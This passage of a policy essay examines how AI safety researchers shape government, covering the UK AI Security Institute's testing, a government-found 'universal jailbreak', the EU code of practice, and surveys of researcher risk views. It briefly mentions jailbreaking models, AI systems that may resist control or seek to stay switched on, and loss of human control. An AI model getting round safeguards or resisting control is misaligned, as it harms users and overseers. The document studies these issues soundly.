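The staff fit the definition of an insider cohort better than most Washington fellows because they work together on one subject. Many also come from the companies whose products they test. According to the AI Security Institute's biographies, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led the governance team at OpenAI, while its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. That experience enables them to find faults in a frontier model, but it also creates the risk of capture, particularly as the institute depends on those companies for access.

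Leung holds a second post as the prime minister's AI adviser. De Zoete, who advised Prime Minister Sunak in 2023, was one of the institute's two directors by November 2026. The Economic Section had a comparable position in wartime Britain, but it worked on a budget that the government could pass, whereas the institute works on products that private companies own.

### Two changes of prime minister

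Sunak lost the July 2024 election, and the institute has since served two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Labour kept the staff and the agreements with companies. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the technology secretary said the institute would focus on threats such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. Most of its technical work was already on threats of this kind. The new name also suited a British government that was trying to get along with the Trump administration.

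The name change probably had little effect on the researchers. Work on alignment continued, and the institute appointed a head of alignment that April. The change was a bigger loss for people who had hoped a public body would examine discrimination by AI systems.

WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report, implies an annual budget of roughly $80 million for UK AISI, eight times the American centre's. In October 2026 the government promised the institute a further £120 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the pledge followed security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models, and a day when organisations around the world took websites offline because AI had found serious flaws in a common programming language. Both this crisis and the institute's three years of useful work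 gave it a good opportunity to ask for money.

The same budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security, *Budget comments*, 2026). The institute might have expected to do this work itself. Its specialists may advise the new unit, or the institute may compete with it for recruits.

### Seventeen days without access

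The institute has never had a legal right to see an unreleased model. In 2023 the leading companies promised Sunak "deep model access" for the taskforce's researchers, according to a forum copy of the taskforce's first report, *[Linkpost] Frontier AI Taskforce*. By early 2024 the AI Safety Institute had begun testing models before release. DSIT reports that the institute has now tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the main developers.

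The weakness of this arrangement became obvious in September 2026, when the White House asked frontier companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access took 17 days to return. The institute's researchers had no statutory right to the models, so they lost access at a foreign government's request, even though the institute had not lost any expertise or offended any company.

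Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation, but even that might not be enough. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain before the institute had tested it. A company under pressure from Washington might then release the model everywhere else and make British customers wait. The rule would put more pressure on companies if other countries had it too, which is one reason to work on international standards.

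They recommend that the institute rely less on privileged access. The institute could help set requirements for private testing firms and build up Inspect, its free software for evaluating models, which other countries' institutes and independent testers already use. Inspect is a tool in Hirschman and Berman's sense. If every tester records results in the same format, the format's design choices will affect what regulators notice, including regulators who have never spoken to anyone at the institute. This influence would continue even if the institute lost its access again.

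### What companies changed

The best evidence of the institute's influence is the fixes companies have made to particular models. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that British and American government testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. Anthropic wrote that it had responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking that technique. OpenAI reported the same month that the institute's findings had led to fixes in its own products.

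These cases avoid much of the selection problem that affects the history of economists in government. The testers reported a specific fault and the company then changed the part of the product that had it, which selection can't easily explain. The companies' own testers might have found the faults later. A company also gains something by showing that it listens to governments, though it wouldn't invent a fault in its own product to do so.

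Ministers make broader claims. Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the institute's tests have found a large number of vulnerabilities. He told Computer Weekly that the government works with developers to find and fix such faults before people use the systems widely. Counts of vulnerabilities are hard to interpret because trivial and serious faults count equally. The share of serious faults that companies had fixed by the release date would be more useful.

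None of these accounts describes a company delaying or cancelling a release because of what the institute found. The case of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra suggests how companies usually proceed after the institute's tests. The institute had built a very difficult cyberattack exercise that it expected to use for months. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the model finished it in 5 hours and 18 minutes at a cost of $50. The institute had tested a pre-release version, and the government's cyber security centre pointed out that the tested models lacked the barriers against cyberattacks that public models have. OpenAI still released the model, with stricter safeguards and an extra security review for customers wanting wider access. It may have chosen those safeguards partly because of the British results, or may have planned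 them already.

The government did more with these results than the company is known to have done. The cyber security centre warned that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, and told organisations to disconnect any system that didn't need the internet. One of its senior officials admitted that only the urgency of the advice was new. The test therefore seems to have made the centre's advice more urgent, although a cyberattack that shut down online benefit services the week before might have had the same effect.

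### The letter to Burnham

On 30 November 2026, the day before the Astra results came out, Burnham, who had already seen them, told a committee of senior MPs that humanity must keep control of AI. He also read out parts of *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). They wrote that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but said they were highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that they also warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows these techniques will work for much more capable systems.

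Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and four principles that he wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt in 2027. These include independent checks on how developers manage risk. He also gave the institute the job of publishing details of new international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

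Prime ministers rarely name specialists as a source of a decision. In the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister attributes his statement to the institute, conversations with the companies and other leaders. He also praises Sunak, a political opponent, for founding the institute. This is still incomplete evidence of influence under the definition Christensen borrows, because outsiders don't know what the directors hoped he would do, and they may have wanted a law.

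Several other things pushed Burnham the same way. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that Saturday. Officials had learned of more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked the question, had helped write a committee report a fortnight earlier that contained many of the same principles. Burnham had also promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda.

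The directors sent the letter on a Sunday, and Burnham quoted it the next day at a hearing he knew was coming. The timing also suggests that Downing Street may well have asked for the letter because he already intended to speak. Blinder complains of this use of experts, but Haas's reply also applies. Burnham can now hardly ignore a body whose warning he read to Parliament, and its staff will write the first version of the standards.

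Burnham also went further than the passage he read out, which calls it highly uncertain how far AI can go in building better AI without people. He added, in his own words, that this prospect seemed to have come a lot closer in recent months, and some news reports credited the remark to the institute. Researchers whose main contribution is a careful statement of uncertainty have little control over it once a politician repeats it.

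### Why there is still no frontier AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. No such bill has appeared, and the government's AI policy update of 7 September 2026 lists none. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

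Ministers have since sounded more willing to act. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government agreed to examine how companies could report near misses (Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*). But the only bill in Downing Street's announcement of 30 November is about cyber security. It will require essential services, data centres and IT suppliers to meet tougher standards and report serious attacks within 24 hours. If a criminal used a frontier model to break into a hospital's computers, the bill would require the hospital to report the attack but would place no new duty on the model's developer.

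The institute's researchers may not be responsible for this gap. They work in a research body, while policy officials elsewhere in the department draft bills and ministers decide whether to introduce them. Civil servants also can't publicly campaign for a law their ministers don't want. Ministers had reasons to delay that no test result would remove, including the hope of American investment and good relations with Trump.

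The institute could even have made a law seem less urgent. As long as companies share their models and fix the problems testers find, a minister can reasonably ask what a law would add. The loss of access in September was a good argument for one, but it lasted only 17 days. Voluntary testing might delay a law, much as the Treasury's small concessions to Keynesians may have delayed a larger change in the 1930s.

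In October the AI Security Institute published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need, and said it would work with industry to develop them. Parliament could later turn such practices into legal duties, which would save a bill's drafters a great deal of time. Companies could also adopt the convenient ones and cite them as a reason not to legislate. On Hall's scale, Britain made a second-order change when it created the institute. Burnham's principle of human control might become a new goal, but so far no policy instrument requires companies to follow it.

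### How specialists drafted the European code

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, a law that puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe, and heavier duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

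In the European Commission, the job belongs to the AI Office. When the Commission set out the office's structure in 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists. Only one of the five original units dealt with AI safety, while the others worked on regulation, research, innovation and beneficial uses of AI. The 140 figure is therefore not comparable with the British institute's 100 technical staff. The Commission also generally has to hire citizens of EU countries, which excludes most American and British researchers.

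The European Commission made up for its shortage of in-house experts by bringing in outsiders. The AI Act's duties are broad, so companies needed more specific guidance. The Commission asked 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to lead the drafting of a code of practice. One was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist also on the British institute's advisory board. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others took part. The drafters published three versions for comment and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks late.

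Under the chapter on safety and security, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept from a model, tests the model against that limit, and reports the results to the AI Office. Companies have to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. With some exceptions, they must also let qualified outsiders test the model. Previously, these practices existed mainly in research papers and companies' own policies.

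Safety researchers probably had more influence on this text than on any other law-like document so far. Civil rights groups objected that the drafters had put risks such as large-scale discrimination in a lesser category, which resembles the complaint about AI fellows in Washington. Industry lobbied against the heavier requirements, and later drafts were shorter and looser in places. The chairs wrote the text, but the Commission and the member states had to approve it.

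Companies can also refuse to sign. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act, while companies that don't sign must show it some other way. Most leading developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Both companies still have duties under the Act.

### Who decides in Brussels

The table follows the Commission's main powers over general-purpose models, as the Act sets them out.

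| Step | What specialists do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the computing threshold | Advise on which measure still picks out dangerous models | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states object |
| Raising an alarm | A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send a formal alert | The Commission chooses whether to act on it |
| Demanding information | Work out which records and test results would settle the question | The Commission, in a request that its lawyers must be able to defend |
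| Testing a model | AI Office staff or appointed experts run the tests, if necessary with the source code | The Commission, after consulting the member states' AI board |
| Restricting or recalling a model | Supply the evidence of risk | The Commission |
| Imposing a fine | Supply the evidence of a breach | The Commission, subject to the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission is likely to demand information early in any case, because it can order a test of compliance only if the information it has gathered isn't enough. In a binding request, it has to state the legal basis and purpose, list what the company must provide and set a deadline. It can fine a company that ignores the request or sends misleading answers up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, 3% is $1.2 billion. UK AISI has no comparable power to demand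 information and fine companies that don't comply.

Specialists can assess whether a company's tests support its safety claims. Suppose a company reports that its model failed to help novices make a pathogen. A lawyer can check that the report covers the required subjects and arrived on time, but a specialist would also ask whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals, how many attempts each volunteer made, and whether better prompting would have changed the result. If the Commission doesn't ask for those details, it will learn very little from the report, even if the report meets the formal requirements.

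A small team could manage this work if it read every model report and tested only the few models that worried it. As an invented example, suppose ten companies each send four reports a year, and two specialists need three weeks to go through each one properly. The 40 reports would take 240 person-weeks, or between five and six people working 44 weeks a year. If the office also repeated the tests for every model, and each took ten people six weeks, it would need another 2,400 person-weeks, or about 55 more people.

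### Expertise without power, and power without expertise

The contrast between British expertise and European Commission power describes the law more accurately than it describes what each has been able to do. The British institute has got companies to repair their safeguards without any legal power, and the Commission got a detailed technical code without hiring the people who led the drafting.

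Legal power may even make some of the technical work harder. A company that shows British testers a weakness gets free help fixing it. If it shows the same weakness to the AI Office, it may be handing over evidence for a fine, so its lawyers will want to read every answer first. The Commission's power to demand documents doesn't extend to making a company's engineers candid. On the other hand, a company can stop cooperating with the British institute without breaking the law, but it can't lawfully refuse a binding request from the Commission.

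Relying on outside experts also has limits. Academics could write a code because the drafting was a finite task that took several months. Enforcement goes on for years, involves trade secrets, and requires someone to remember what the company claimed about its last model. The scientific panel can warn the Commission, and some of its members could help with tests, but they have other jobs. In Haas's terms, the code could become the office's routine, but maintaining it would require permanent staff who know the reason for each requirement.

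Researchers would therefore achieve different things in these two institutions. Another good tester in London would probably find more faults, but would do little to change what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. In Brussels, a few people who know what to demand and can recognise an evasive answer could make the Commission's existing powers much more useful. They would still have to convince superiors who weigh other matters. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, in his view, discriminate against American technology companies, so a commissioner deciding whether to recall an American model would have to consider the risk to European exporters as well as the test results.

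## Surveys and staffing data: do AI safety researchers resemble earlier cohorts?

Britain and the European Commission both need more people who can judge frontier models, and AI safety researchers are the obvious recruits. They differ from the economists of earlier decades in three ways: they agree more about the danger than about the remedy, there are probably only one or two thousand of them worldwide, and many of the most experienced work for the companies a government would want them to check.

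### How worried AI researchers are

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about catastrophic risk since 2016. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the fourth round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

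The group asked how likely it is that advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that they were 5% and 16.2% the year before. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion could have doubled the median. The spread of answers matters more for a cohort. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 26% of respondents put the chance at 25% or more, and nearly half put it below 10%.

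A low response rate can distort these figures. Suppose only 35% of all researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, but they are twice as likely as the others to reply. They would then make up 0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.65), or about 52%, of the replies, close to the 51% that AI Impacts found. Nobody knows whether worried researchers are more likely to reply, but the Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* suggests that self-selection can have a large effect. The audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the event began.

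*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasons in between. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, and a single very bad cyberattack might cost that much, so the gap between this result and the far less alarming AI Impacts result may be smaller than it looks.

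Open-ended questions give different results again. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio.hu. This is compatible with the AI Impacts survey, since someone can take a 10% chance of disaster seriously and still worry more about disinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, while fewer than half said the same about powerful AI with badly set goals. A minister who consulted AI researchers at random would therefore hear a lot about false information, including deepfakes.

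### Why they disagree, and whether it matters

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, again about 10% of those invited. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that people can turn off if it misbehaves, and thought talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second thought advanced systems will develop drives of their own and may resist control. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated.

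Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts. That may help, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so explanations might change fewer minds than the correlation suggests.

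The safety researchers in Field's sample agreed strongly with one another. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. But all their averages are multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven of them answered, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their shared training and views look like the beginnings of an insider cohort, but we can't infer much about the whole field from them.

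Economists agreed on more, at least about trade. When J. R. Kearl and colleagues surveyed American economists in the 1970s, 97% accepted, some with provisos, that tariffs and import quotas reduce general welfare. They were much more divided over how to run monetary policy. The 1985 survey of graduate students described earlier found that Chicago and Harvard were similarly divided over inflation. The Chicago Boys belonged to a school within the profession whose members agreed with one another, so they did not need the support of the whole profession.

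AI safety may be a school of this kind within AI research. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that people interested in effective altruism and existential risk have merged into an epistemic community, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. That community fits two of Haas's four elements, shared values and a shared belief about what causes the danger. It fits the other two less well, because safety researchers still argue about whether laboratory tests predict how a model will behave after release, and they have several policy aims.

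### Which proposals they would bring

Experts agree much more on measures for finding out what AI systems can do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) asked 92 experts from companies, universities and civil society whether they agreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release and let outsiders audit their models.

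In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk. The specialists rated incident reporting highest, followed by assessments and audits before release. Only 8% of them worked in industry, and Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Respondents had to assume that the law would require each measure and that a competent regulator would oversee it.

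In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 American experts in early 2025 which legal and policy approaches were desirable and feasible. Over three rounds the panel became more sceptical about feasibility, and it ended up preferring voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. Mandatory audits were among the least promising options. An audit can be an excellent idea and still have little chance of getting through Congress, so a researcher who has thought only about whether a measure would work can't tell a minister whether it could be adopted.

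| Proposal | Evidence of support | Evidence of division |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 70–91% expect it to reduce risk, depending on the risk (Uuk and colleagues) | Little in these surveys |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% (Uuk and colleagues) | Little in these surveys |
| Outside audits before release | 62–87% (Uuk and colleagues) | Making them compulsory is among the least promising options (Romanosky and colleagues) |
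| Red lines that halt development or release | 51–78% (Uuk and colleagues) | Support varies widely with the type of risk |
| Licensing | No direct measure | Government restrictions on who may act, the nearest category, are among the least promising (Romanosky and colleagues) |
| Slower development | 34% prefer it (AI Impacts) | 34% prefer faster development (AI Impacts) |

Researchers disagree most about how fast AI should be developed, and small changes in wording seem to affect their answers. AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic. When another survey asked whether developers should build AI as quickly as possible, four in ten said no and 29% said yes, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone who likes the present pace could answer no to the second question without wanting a slowdown.

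Opinion may have moved since then. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly 40% wanted companies to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's (2026) *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* puts support for slowing or stopping at more than half, which may combine two answers from the same poll. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 34% from 2024.

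More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement in July 2026 asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who disagree about whether to slow down now can all support having the option. A cohort could prepare a plan for slowing development in advance, as Friedman recommended, and wait for a crisis.

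The Chicago economists had settled some arguments of this kind among themselves by the time they finished *El ladrillo*. The nearest equivalent in AI safety is probably the European code of practice, which sets out in great detail how companies should look for danger. But a government also needs to know what to do when a company finds a danger and wants to release the model anyway, and the surveys suggest that researchers agree much less about that.

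### How many there are, and how long they stay

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same author estimated 300 and 100 for 2022. A reader objected that the analysis omits dozens of organisations doing at least some AI safety work, so the true totals may be considerably higher.

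This many researchers would be more than enough for one government, given that about a dozen economists wrote most of Chile's programme. But if 20 governments each wanted 30 technical specialists, they would need 600 people, as many as the whole technical field had in 2025.

Few AI specialists go into government straight from a doctorate. In 2022, about 0.7% of new AI PhDs in North America entered government and about 71% went into industry, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which uses a survey of computer science departments. These figures are only a rough guide to supply, because many safety researchers have no doctorate and some people enter government later.

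Pay is one likely reason. Most American federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. Anthropic has advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting any shares in the company, and the best-known researchers get far more. A researcher who could earn $600,000 a year at a company, including shares, would give up $840,000 by spending two years in a government job that pays $180,000. Even the salary that Britain's AI Security Institute advertised for its research chief would be unremarkable at a leading AI company.

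With a pay gap this large, people who take the government job are more likely to be wealthy already or to care a great deal about AI risk. Those who care about the risk may stay more united than people who came for the salary, and politicians who distrust them may also be more likely to see them as a movement.

Neither the American testing centre nor the British institute seems to publish figures on how long its specialists stay, so this comparison uses contract lengths instead. The Horizon and British contracts described earlier mostly run for one or two years. Sergio de Castro advised or served the Chilean government for more than eight years, and British Keynesians had colleagues in the Treasury for about thirty. A specialist on a two-year contract may well leave before a policy window opens. A programme can make up for this by keeping the post filled, if each newcomer learns from their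 predecessor.

### Hiring from the companies they would oversee

Anyone who has trained a frontier model probably did so at one of a few companies. A government that hires such people takes two risks, and reducing one may not reduce the other. The first is that a tester may be captured, because they own shares in a former employer, trust old colleagues too readily or hope to return. The second is that politicians may assume the tester is captured or belongs to the wrong side, and ignore or remove them, as the White House did with Collin Burns.

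Officials also leave government for AI companies, which adds to both risks. Elizabeth Kelly, the American centre's first director, and Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated the chip controls, both joined Anthropic after leaving government. An official who may soon want a job at a company has a reason not to antagonise it, though neither move shows that Kelly or Chhabra favoured Anthropic while in office.

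Governments mostly rely on three kinds of rule.

- **Recusal** keeps officials out of particular decisions. American criminal law forbids them to take part in a matter that would affect their own or their spouse's finances. A separate ethics rule generally keeps new officials away from matters in which a recent employer is a party for one year, unless the agency authorises them to take part.
- **Divestment** means selling the shares that create the conflict. American officials who have to sell can often postpone the tax on their gains. Shares in a private company may be hard to sell quickly, and the legal exemption for small shareholdings covers only publicly traded ones.
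- **Waiting periods** apply after officials leave. Senior American officials generally may not lobby their old agency for a year, and senior British civil servants need approval for outside jobs for two years.

Recusal can deprive a small office of much of its relevant expertise. A testing team of 25 might include ten people who have worked at frontier companies, four of them at company A. If those four are recused when A submits a model, the team loses four of its ten members with frontier experience, and they are the ones who know A's methods best. The office could authorise them to explain how A's systems work while others judge the model. It could also try to recruit from several companies, so that no single recusal disables it.

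The one-year rule on former employers covers the test of a particular company's model, but it usually doesn't cover a general regulation for all developers, even though such a regulation can favour the largest companies by imposing costs that small rivals can't afford. An official who still owned shares in a former employer might have to withdraw from work on the regulation too, but one who had sold them could continue.

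Stricter rules would probably reduce both capture and the number of applicants. A researcher barred from every AI company for two years after leaving government would have few other places to do the same work. No rule on shares or jobs would satisfy a politician who objects to someone simply because of where they used to work.

### Private evidence and knowledge that dates

Economists in the 1970s could study inflation and unemployment from official statistics, but private companies hold much of the important evidence about frontier AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), for instance, is an attempt to judge from outside whether AI is speeding up AI research. Part of its evidence is Anthropic's report that its own researchers thought the Mythos model had made them about four times as productive, which the paper describes as a likely overestimate.

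Of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use, so outsiders may soon see even less. AI Impacts thinks its survey sample already contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues it recruits from. The best-known measure of expert opinion therefore probably underrepresents the people who know the newest systems best.

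A researcher who moves from a company to a ministry immediately loses access to much of this evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that efforts to promote outside testing depend heavily on trained evaluators and on access to models or information about them. A government can hire the evaluators and still lack the access, as the British institute's loss of access showed. Government testers who keep their access know things that almost no academic does, which gives them an authority in Whitehall or Washington that economists never quite had. Their work is also harder to check, because outside experts can't repeat a test without access to the model.

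The researchers' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that Claude models released in 2025 made better AI research decisions than people about half the time, and that by April 2026 Mythos did so 64% of the time. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. By the summer, someone who left OpenAI in January to join a regulator would have had an outdated idea of how their former colleagues worked. The AI Impacts survey answers were already 21 months old when the group published them.

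Some knowledge dates more slowly. Knowing how to design a fair test, or why a test can understate a model's abilities, should be useful for years, while knowing which trick currently gets round a model's safeguards may be useful for weeks. As an invented example, suppose a quarter of a researcher's still-useful knowledge of current systems becomes useless every six months. After two years, about 32% (0.75⁴) would still be useful, though the researcher might by then be much better at getting a paper approved by a ministry.

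The Chicago economists didn't have this problem, since ministers were still putting ideas from their 1973 text into law in 1980. A government could keep its AI knowledge current by sending staff back to research for a while, or by replacing them every couple of years. Both methods reintroduce the conflicts of interest that waiting periods are meant to prevent, and frequent replacement also means losing people just as they learn how government works. One compromise is to keep a permanent core of officials who know the institution and rotate researchers through the testing teams. The permanent staff would need enough technical knowledge to tell when the newcomers were wrong.
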